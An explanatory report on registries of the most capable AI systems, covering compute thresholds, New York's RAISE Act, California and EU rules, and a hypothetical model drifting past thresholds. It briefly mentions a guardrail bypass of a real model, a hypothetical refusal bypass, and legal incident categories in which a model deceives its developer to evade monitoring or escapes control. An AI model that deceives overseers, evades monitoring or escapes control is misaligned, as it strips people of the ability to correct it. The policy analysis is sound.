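# Registries of the most capable AI systems: setting the threshold, tracking change and requiring re-review

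## What is a registry of advanced AI systems, and why is it hard to keep current?

A registry of advanced AI systems is an official list of the most capable AI models, or of the companies that make them. Being listed carries legal duties or privileges. The most capable general-purpose models of their time are called frontier models, and which models qualify changes as AI improves. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023, when Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed that registration begin slightly above its level. By late 2026 it is several generations behind. Laws need a more stable definition, and each has its own. New York's definition, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, covers a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.

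The entries can be models or makers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers and leave particular models alone, and New York will publish a list of developers under the rules in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). (Software engineers also use "model registry" for a private database in which they compare training runs. That is a different thing.)

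### What a registry is for

The most basic use of a registry is to show which systems exist. Hadfield and her co-authors complained in 2023 that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose, and even the companies could only guess what their rivals were building.

With a registry, a legislature can also require an outside audit, or better protection against theft, for every registered model with a given property, and officials can check who has complied. A registry would also help officials trace incidents. If they found that a model was used in a cyberattack, they could look up who is responsible for it, which version was on the market and what tests the developer had run. Company registers already serve a similar purpose, since a registered company must name an agent who can accept legal papers, so that an injured party has someone to sue.

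### Licences, notifications and voluntary tests

A licence is permission to begin an activity, which an authority grants only after deciding that the person or product meets a standard, and which it can later withdraw. Doctors and drug factories need licences. Under plain registration, the developer files the facts, the office records them, and the model goes on sale without the office judging whether it meets a standard.

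In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for a mandatory review that could block any frontier model that fails it, which is much closer to a licence. US federal policy has so far taken the opposite approach. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), signed in June, sets up a voluntary framework for frontier models and states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

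In practice, registration can come close to licensing. Hadfield and colleagues would make it unlawful to deploy or use a large model that is not on the registry, and would remove developers who file deceptive disclosures. A developer removed from the registry is about as badly off as one who has lost a licence. The remaining difference is that the registration office checks whether the filing is true and complete, not whether the model is safe.

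A notification duty obliges a developer to report an event. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies training models above 10^26 operations, for example, to tell the government about the training, the security around it and the results of certain tests. A notification can be accurate when filed and never updated, but a registry entry is supposed to stay accurate because other people rely on it, and most of the difficulty of keeping a registry comes from that requirement. Some schemes combine features of both. According to the research group Convergence Analysis, China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms require providers to file with a state registry within 10 days of publication, when the public already has the product.

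Under a voluntary testing agreement, a developer chooses to let a government examine a model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This testing reveals far more about a model than any registration form would, but as Sexton points out, a company can withdraw at any time.

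### A worked-out proposal

The fullest design for an AI registry is a proposal that predates New York's law. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) set out what a national government should list, when, and with what information. Registration would not require developers to obtain a licence or meet a safety standard, because they thought the science of testing AI was too immature to support either requirement.

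The main test for inclusion in these registries is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A chip that sustains a thousand trillion operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and ten thousand such chips would take a little under four months. Training compute appeals to regulators in large part because developers can calculate it from their hardware and the length of the training run.

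As an example of workable numbers, McKernon and colleagues suggest that a developer should register any model that meets one of four conditions:

- at least 10^26 operations of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data, a token being a word or a piece of one;
- at least 10^12 active parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model that it uses on a typical input;
- at least 10^23 operations, if the training data come mainly from a high-risk field or the model demonstrably makes dangerous work in that field easier. The fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattack, and AI that can copy or improve itself.

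They chose these values to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and to include the next generation. They would have preferred to test what models can do, but they thought the tests available in 2024 were inadequate, so they used size, data and compute as stand-ins.

Developers would have to register a model before deploying it publicly. McKernon and colleagues considered requiring registration earlier, noting that American law requires a pesticide to be registered before manufacture begins. They also accepted that a model could do harm while still in the laboratory, for instance if someone stole it. The case against earlier registration is that a developer cannot describe the abilities of a model it has not finished, and that many models never reach the public.

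The filing would name the developer and a contact, and describe the model's size, compute, type and amount of training data, general architecture, hardware, security, intended uses and monitoring after release. It would also state whether outsiders can download the model. Developers would submit the results of any tests they had run, but no particular test would be required, and they would not have to disclose the sources or copyright status of their training data. Only approved officials would see most of this information. The public could check whether a model was registered, and business customers would have to check or face a fine. Developers who failed to file would also face fines, set as a share of turnover or by the day.

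McKernon and colleagues also considered how a registry should handle new versions of a model. They note that GPT-3 was a family of eight models when it was published and had since grown to at least fifty, so requiring a full filing for each would be unreasonable. They would instead let a developer register a family, described by its most capable members. A new version needs a full submission only if it exceeds the family's previous best by about 20 percent in size, compute or training data, or in a test of some dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer only has to submit its name. A version deployed more than two years after the first registration must start a new family. The developer confirms or corrects the entry twice a year.

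### How a definition misses

A definition is under-inclusive if it misses things it was meant to catch, and over-inclusive if it catches things it was not meant to. A threshold based on total parameters can be over-inclusive because some models contain a huge number of parameters but use only a small fraction at a time, and smaller models that use all of theirs can outperform them. QMoE, for example, has 1.6 × 10^12 parameters in total, so a threshold of 10^12 would wrongly list it among the world's most capable systems. McKernon and colleagues therefore count active parameters in their example. They add their fourth condition to avoid under-inclusion, because a specialised biology model can be dangerous but too small to reach a single threshold of 10^26 training operations.

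Distillation makes under-inclusion worse. It means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another so that it picks up similar abilities. For example, a company might collect a million worked answers from a large model and train a small one to imitate them. The small model's own training compute is then a poor guide to what it can do. New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, addressed this by covering models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra's summary. The legislature has since replaced that text.

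Scaffolding is the software, tools and prompts around a model that let it act. A language model on its own returns text. If a program runs the code the model writes, feeds back the error messages and lets it try again, the model can finish a piece of software that it would have got wrong in one attempt, without any change to the model itself.

### One model over two years

Together, these create three problems: where to set the threshold for registration, what to do when a registered system changes, and when to review it again. To see how each arises, suppose a company called Alder trains a model called Heron in a country that has adopted the McKernon proposal as written.

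In January of the first year, Alder finishes training Heron at 9 × 10^25 operations and releases it. Heron is just under the threshold, so Alder does not register it, although it performs as well as a rival's registered model. In March Alder fine-tunes Heron, giving it a further, shorter round of training that adds 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The total is now 1.05 × 10^26, and Heron should go on the registry. But the proposal lets developers report compute to within 10 percent, so Alder could report 9.5 × 10^25 and stay within the permitted error. Meanwhile, a small firm uses 10^24 operations to distil Heron into its own model, which does most of what Heron does but is far below the threshold.

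Suppose Alder registers anyway. In September it releases scaffolding that lets Heron work unattended for a day, where before it needed a person every few minutes. Heron's size, compute and data have not changed. A test of dangerous abilities might detect the difference, but McKernon and colleagues say that reliable tests for this purpose did not yet exist. The following spring Alder issues two updates, each with 15 percent more training compute than the version before. Neither reaches the 20 percent that would require a full submission, though together they add 32 percent. A drafter could close that gap by measuring increases from the last full filing. The scaffolding is harder to address, because the registry describes the model and the new ability comes from the software around it.

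By the next January, Alder has not changed Heron for months, and every line of its entry is correct. But an outside researcher has found a way of phrasing requests that gets past Heron's refusals and reveals an unrecorded skill at breaking into computer networks. Training methods have also improved. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given standard halves every eight to nine months, which amounts to a six- to eightfold drop over two years. A newcomer could now match the Heron of that first March with roughly 1.5 × 10^25 operations and never have to register, so the registry would list Heron but could omit equally capable systems.

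Under the proposal, Alder confirms twice a year that the facts in the entry are right, but no one is responsible for reopening the entry to assess the old model afresh. The two-year rule applies only to new versions. This is a fair consequence of designing a registry without safety standards, but it means the proposal only partly solves the third problem.

Something like the researcher's discovery has already happened. In June 2026, Sexton writes, a company found a way around the guardrails on Fable 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, and alerted officials who had taken no part in the model's earlier safety evaluations. Officials had no settled procedure for reviewing the model again, so they improvised one. The government issued an export control directive that suspended access to the model worldwide, and later lifted the restrictions without explaining why.

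### Why older lists are worth studying

Governments have long kept lists of dangerous or powerful things, and those in pesticide, chemical and drug law are the closest comparisons to a registry of advanced AI systems. Regulators in these fields face three similar problems, and they have had decades to find out which definitions fail. First, the lists are long. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, covers every substance that a company makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year. Second, new products keep arriving and knowledge about old ones keeps growing, which is why the United States came to reassess pesticides it had registered decades earlier. Third, makers adapt to the rules. A chemist who knows exactly which molecules a drug law names can make a slightly different one, much as an AI developer who knows the compute threshold can stop just short of it. The comparison is weakest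 on the second problem, because a developer can update an AI model overnight and keep the name, while a regulator who reopens the file on a molecule is looking at the same substance with better evidence.

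## Which registers already exist, and what must be filed?

AI registers are much newer than the pesticide and chemical lists. New York opened its register of large frontier AI developers on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to sign up. California and Illinois have passed similar laws without creating a register. The EU's AI Act provides for a public list of models, and companies in China file algorithms and AI services with the state.

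### New York's register of developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on the day of the registration deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change its text. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her complaint that the bill put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the replacement, which closely follows California's law, on 27 March 2026, according to another law firm's note, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

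The replacement, published by the New York State Senate (2026) as Senate Bill 8828, has two tiers of developer. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million a year, counting its affiliates, is a large frontier developer, and only large frontier developers register. The Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

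A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the system's costs. The statement must contain:

- the company's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- its owners, which for a private company means everyone who holds 5 percent or more or has done so in the past five years, and for a publicly traded one means holders of 50 percent or more;
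- three people whom the state can contact.

A laboratory within a publicly traded group may have to name only its parent company, while a privately held laboratory has to list its main past and present investors.

The statement covers only the company. A developer need not give its models' names, size, training compute or test results, details that made up most of the filing McKernon and colleagues proposed. One advantage of this omission is that New York can require registration from the start of training, before there is a finished model to describe.

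The oversight office could probably ask for more without new legislation. It decides the form of the statement, which must include "all the information required by the office", and it may write rules that add reporting or publication duties. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has asked for more. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), an article on a small news site, noted that the portal was behind a login two days after it opened.

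### When a developer must file again

A developer renews its statement every two years. It must renew sooner if ownership of the frontier model passes to someone else, or if the information in the last statement changes materially. The first trigger is odd, because the statement does not have to identify any model. The second depends on what the developer had to report, so training a new model does not trigger a renewal, although a new investor buying 6 percent of a private company does change the reported facts.

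Suppose that Alder, the invented company whose model Heron gradually passed the compute threshold, is large enough to have to register in New York. New York counts later training together with the original run, so Heron's second round of training brings it within the Act, and Alder files. Six months later, Alder releases the scaffolding that lets Heron work unattended for a day. An outsider then finds a way to bypass Heron's refusals, and after that Alder trains a second, far more capable model. None of these events requires a new statement before the two years are up, because Alder's name, addresses, owners and contacts haven't changed. But Alder may well have to refile if one of its three contacts resigns.

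So the renewal keeps the company's details current, but no official has to look at a model again because of it.

### The office, the fee and the public list

The Act makes an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, responsible for the register. Earlier accounts of the Act name the department, and later ones name the office, DIGIT. It is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, and it opened the portal, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office is still very small. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the appointment of a deputy director, Marc Gilman, on 21 September, seven weeks before registration began.

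Hochul has launched a research centre at the state university in Binghamton, with $55 million in donations and capital funding, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review companies' safety documents, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state is more likely to learn much about what particular models can do through this centre than through the disclosure statements.

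Registered developers pay the cost of administering the Act, which the Department of Financial Services divides among them in pro rata shares. The Act sets no amount and does not specify whether the shares are equal or depend on a company's size. If administering the Act cost $5 million a year and five companies paid equal shares, each would owe $1 million. If ten companies registered, each would owe $500,000.

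DIGIT must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, without their contact details. The text does not make clear whether the public will also see who owns them. Chip Dispatch expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be on the list, though as Bot Mutiny pointed out, neither the Act nor the state's announcement of the portal named any companies. To find a company that should have filed but did not, officials will need to learn about its revenue and training runs from other sources.

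### What developers publish themselves

A frontier developer of either tier must publish a transparency report on its own website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer.

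A large frontier developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

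Copying these reports into one table would produce a rough register of models. It would contain release dates and intended uses but could lack size and training compute, because the Act does not require developers to publish either. Developers may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years.

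Large frontier developers must also publish a frontier AI framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. It covers the thresholds at which they treat a model's abilities as dangerous, the protections they then apply, and their security against theft of unreleased models. It also covers how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. Developers must review the framework at least once a year, and must publish and justify any material change within thirty days.

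Each company writes its own framework, and the state can then penalise it for breaking the rules it has set. This lets the rules keep up with the technology without new legislation, but it also gives companies a reason to commit to little, because fewer commitments make a violation less likely. To limit this, the Act lists ten subjects that every framework must describe in detail, but it leaves the level of protection to the company.

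### What only the state sees

Every three months, or on another schedule that DIGIT accepts, a large frontier developer must send DIGIT a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. This duty in the Act is narrower than Spangler's description of it as quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk in general. It is still valuable because it covers models that a company uses internally before release, which a register limited to released models would miss.

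Frontier developers of both tiers must report critical safety incidents. They have 72 hours from the time they determine that an incident has happened, or learn enough to reasonably believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and death or injury results;
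- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can happen before anyone suffers harm. If a thief copied the weights of a frontier model and no one died or was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this Act. In June 2026 a company found a way around the guardrails on Fable 5, and that would probably fall outside the definition too, unless someone had used it to do serious damage. This is a large gap in a scheme meant to alert officials to new dangers, since the best time to act is often when a dangerous ability is discovered.

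The state's freedom of information law does not cover these incident reports. DIGIT can share them with other government bodies. From 2028, it will also send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised totals and any changes it recommends to the Act. Members of the public can report incidents too, but DIGIT is only required to review reports from developers.

To avoid duplicate rules, DIGIT may let developers follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of New York's, if the federal one is at least as strict. Developers would still send New York copies of their reports, and a breach of the federal standard would count as a breach of the state Act.

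### Penalties in New York

After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file a disclosure statement or correct false information in one. It can also collect an amount equal to the fees owed. A year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of $500 million, the minimum revenue at which a company must register.

The attorney general can sue for much more than the daily fine, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply when a large frontier developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, fails to report an incident, or violates its framework. The attorney general could argue that a disclosure statement is a required document, and so seek these penalties from a company that chooses to pay the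 daily fine instead of filing one. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James created a unit in November to lead this work. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents as large ones, but the attorney general's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that concealed an incident would break the law without facing any of these fines. The Act also contains a drafting error. The daily fine applies to anyone operating a "large frontier model" without a statement, but the Act never defines that term, although it does define "large frontier developer".

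The Act also gives DIGIT no procedure for refusing a complete statement or removing a company from the list, so a company that violates its safety framework can pay the penalty and stay listed. This makes New York's registry much weaker than the one Hadfield and colleagues propose, under which a developer could lose its place on the registry and with it the right to deploy.

The federal government poses a larger threat to the register. Spangler reports that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. StateScoop describes a draft bill in Congress that would override state AI laws. If either effort succeeded, New York could lose its register before the first companies were due to renew in late 2028.

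### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to Chip Dispatch. California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A developer can therefore write one set of documents for both states. New York adds a register and a shorter deadline, under which a developer would have to report the same incident within three days.

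Without a register, each company works out for itself whether the law covers it, and an official who wants a list of covered companies has to compile one from what the companies publish. That takes little work while there are only a handful of frontier developers, all of them famous, but it would get harder if many lesser-known companies crossed the threshold.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that all three share core requirements for transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires independent audits of whether companies comply, Chip Dispatch reports. California may be moving the same way. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a new system for independent safety audits of AI models, according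 to StateScoop.

The audit probably matters more for safety than the register. New York can penalise a company for breaking its framework, but someone has to discover the breach first. An auditor with access to the company's records might find a breach that a disclosure statement wouldn't reveal. The same large companies are likely to operate in all three states, with much the same framework in each, so an audit for Illinois could supply the evidence for a case in New York.

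### Lists of models and lists of services

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission of each general-purpose model "with systemic risk", roughly the Act's equivalent of a frontier model, and the Commission must publish a list of these models. A company with three such models would have three entries on the EU list and one in New York. If it built a fourth, it would have to notify the Commission again, but its New York entry would not change.

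China's filings cover algorithms and generative AI services. Providers of recommendation algorithms must file within ten working days of starting a service. A list of services can differ greatly from a list of models, because ten apps may run on one model, and an app may switch models without changing its name. Officials can use a list of services to see which products are reaching the public and who is responsible for them, but it is a poor guide to how many frontier models exist or what they can do.

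| Regime | What the list names | What developers file or publish |
|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Companies | A disclosure statement about the company; published frameworks and transparency reports; confidential incident reports within 72 hours |
| California, SB 53 | Neither (no register) | Published frameworks and transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Neither (no register) | Similar duties to California's, plus independent audits |
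| EU, AI Act | Models | A notification to the European Commission for each model with systemic risk |
| China | Algorithms and services | A filing with the state for the algorithm or service |

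## Can training compute mark the boundary?

New York's register and California's disclosure duties both start at 10^26 operations of training compute. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). A compute threshold is easy to apply when it is adopted but works less well over time, and the 10^26 threshold already misses some of the world's strongest models.

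### Calculating the compute

For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the estimate takes one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. To process the token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

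Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure in the research group Epoch AI's list of large models. That is nearly four times the EU's line and a little over a third of New York's. A model of the same size would cross the EU's line after about 4 trillion tokens and New York's after about 41 trillion.

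If a model uses only some of its parameters at a time, the formula counts only the active ones. Suppose a model has 10^12 parameters, uses 50 billion of them on each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10^24, below both thresholds. Counting every parameter would wrongly give 1.2 × 10^26, above both. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for doing tasks well, so a developer has to add that compute separately.

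A developer can check its figure for training compute against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed the chips reached. Outsiders can do the same if they know enough about the hardware. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

When a company publishes neither kind of detail, outsiders have to estimate training compute from test scores. For each test, Epoch AI fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. It then takes the median across tests. When it checked the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to misclassify a model near a threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but its scores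 implied 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly place it above the EU's threshold. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do much of their computation when they answer a question, because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

A developer can usually tell whether its system exceeds the compute threshold, but an official relying on public information often can't. A registry that uses compute therefore needs either honest filings or the power to inspect records.

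### Why legislators chose it

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the main arguments for compute. A developer can measure it, an inspector can verify it, and it is hard to manipulate. It also tracks performance more closely than the number of parameters or the amount of data. A firm that trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens can quickly calculate that it used 8.4 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of New York's threshold, and conclude that the law doesn't cover the model.

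The other major advantage of training compute is that a developer knows roughly how much a run will take before starting it, so a law can impose duties before the model exists. President Biden's 2023 order applied even to companies that had only shown an intent to build a model above its compute threshold. A law that requires a company to protect a model from theft during training needs a test that the company can apply before training ends.

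The argument also depends on compute being related to danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that larger training runs produce more capable models, and that many of their capabilities, such as automated hacking, can do harm as well as good. But it urges regulators to update their thresholds and combine them with other measures. The Institute for Law & AI's paper raises more concern about this reasoning, because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. If either link weakens, a definition based on compute can serve its purpose less well. The link between compute and capability has weakened a good deal since 2024.

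### When the same ability takes less compute

Developers keep finding better ways to train models, so the compute needed for a given ability falls. If it falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes C operations today will take C / r^t after t years. If r is 3, an ability that took 10^26 operations, which is New York's threshold, takes 10^26 / 9 two years later, or about 1.1 × 10^25, which is just above the EU's threshold.

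A threefold annual fall was close to the usual estimate in 2024. The halving time of eight to nine months that McKernon and colleagues cited is equivalent to a 2.5- to 2.8-fold fall each year. A developer's own records now provide some evidence that the fall is at least that fast. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site. These included some models that advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less compute. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms.

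This allows a rough check on how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling. The first model known to have used more than 10^26 operations in training was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10^26. By the end of 2026, Anthropic had built much stronger models with less than 10^26. The compute needed to match Grok-3 therefore fell at least 4.6-fold in at most 22 months, or at least 2.3-fold a year. The true rate must be higher, since the newer models are much stronger than Grok-3. If one of them came out in June 2026 and took 5 × 10^25 operations, the rate would be above fivefold a year. Threefold a year is therefore a cautious estimate for 2026, and fivefold is plausible. At fivefold, an ability that took 10^26 operations would take 4 × 10^24 two years later, which is below even the EU's threshold.

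A single rate is still a simplification. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In the paper's hypothetical example, a new design makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. If real improvements behave like this, the compute needed falls fastest for big developers near the threshold, and small laboratories benefit less than the formula suggests.

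The price of using a model has fallen much faster than the training compute needed for a given level of performance, and the two are easy to confuse. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell about five- to tenfold a year, and cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 10- to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. Putting 10 into the formula would lower a threshold of 10^26 to 10^24 in two years, which is too low. Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to training, such as cheaper chips and tougher competition. A developer can also halve a model's parameters and train it on twice as many tokens, which leaves the estimated training compute unchanged but roughly halves the operations needed for each answer.

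Given McCandlish's disclosure, New York's Act would not require transparency reports for most of this year's Claude models, because it requires them only for frontier models. This would be true even if a single larger model obliged Anthropic to register. Anthropic could still publish the reports voluntarily.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning and called it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so Mythos and Fable, the top of Anthropic's range, may have taken more than 10^26. If they did, New York's threshold still covers the very largest models but not the ones just behind them.

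Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the tenfold cut in the threshold would make up for only a little over two years of progress, or 17 months if it falls fivefold. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, which would shorten these periods.

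### When more and more models cross the line

As chips improve and budgets grow, more developers can afford a training run of any given size. Epoch AI's list, which appears to date from mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 operations and 22 more that might be. Far fewer had passed 10^26. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) put the number at "only a handful" in May 2026, though it relied on Epoch AI's work from the year before.

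Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10^26 would grow from about 30 by the start of 2027 to 235 by 2030. Its cautious and aggressive scenarios gave 10 and 80 models for 2027, and 61 and 528 for 2030. Epoch AI projected the size of the largest training run, assumed that other models would be distributed below it in roughly the historical pattern, and counted how many would exceed each threshold.

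The start of 2027 is less than a month away, and the total looks more likely to be below 30 than above it. An exact comparison isn't possible because companies keep their compute secret for competitive reasons. The projection assumed that the largest runs would keep growing about 4.6-fold a year and that others would follow. At Anthropic, at least, most models have stayed below 10^26. Yet Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's total spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. Much of that money must be going to things other than single huge training runs, such as experiments and serving customers.

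The length of a registry would also depend on what it counts. DeepSeek trained its V3 model further to make R1. Epoch AI counts training runs, so it counts the two as one model. A registry with an entry for every version on sale would be much longer.

Whether a growing list means the definition has become over-inclusive depends on the registry's purpose. If the registry is supposed to hold only the few most advanced models, a threshold that 235 models have crossed is too low. If it is supposed to hold every model that could help someone build a weapon, many of those 235 may belong on it, because improvements in training will probably make a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 much more capable than one trained with 10^26 in 2025. Officials would have too much to read, but that is a different problem from listing harmless models.

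### SB 1047's two answers

California's legislature tried both approaches within a few months. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models, went through several definitions of a "covered model". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares two of them.

The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, as judged by common benchmarks. The performance clause was meant to keep the definition up to date. As training improved, matching the 2024 standard would take less compute, so the law would cover smaller training runs. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, the clause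 would have covered models trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in 2026 and about 1.2 × 10^24 in 2028.

The obvious objection is that the standard stays fixed at 2024. A model with an ability that was remarkable that year would still fall under the law when students could train one like it. The clause was also hard to apply. The first model above 10^26 operations that Epoch AI knows of came out in February 2025, so a developer in 2024 would have had no public example to compare its own model with. The developer also had to predict its model's performance, which is much less certain than adding up operations.

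Critics said the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the performance clause and added a cost floor. To be covered, a model had to take more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, at average market prices for cloud computing. Models made by fine-tuning a covered model had a separate, lower threshold. In 2024 the floor had no effect, because any training run of 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. But the floor was a fixed sum and computing prices fall over time, so a run of that size could eventually cost less than the floor.

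Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, so the final version covers it. If the price per operation halves, the same run costs about $69 million and is no longer covered. A developer would then have to use more than 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. The effective threshold therefore rises as computing gets cheaper. Each operation also yields more ability over time. After two years of threefold annual improvement, a model just under the new threshold would perform like one trained with 1.3 × 10^27 operations at the start.

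The difference shows up if both definitions are applied to four invented training runs in 2026, using the lower price and the threefold rate:

| Training run in 2026 | Cost | May 2024 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 operations | $3 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^25 | $14 million | Covered by the performance clause | Not covered |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | $83 million | Covered | Not covered, because it costs too little |
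| 3 × 10^26 | $208 million | Covered | Covered |

The change from "or" to "and" accounts for most of this, because a condition joined by "or" can only add models to a definition, while one joined by "and" can only remove them. The cost floor had some merit, since a company that spends $100 million on a training run can afford lawyers and safety staff, and a start-up spending a tenth of that may not be able to. But cost reflects a developer's means and shows very little about whether the model is dangerous. The May version was a better definition of dangerous models, despite its vagueness.

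Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither definition took effect. California's later law, SB 53, uses the 10^26 threshold without a performance clause. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, September 2026) reported that SB 53 had not covered a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called this a mistake. McCandlish says the law did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, because it relied on the compute threshold.

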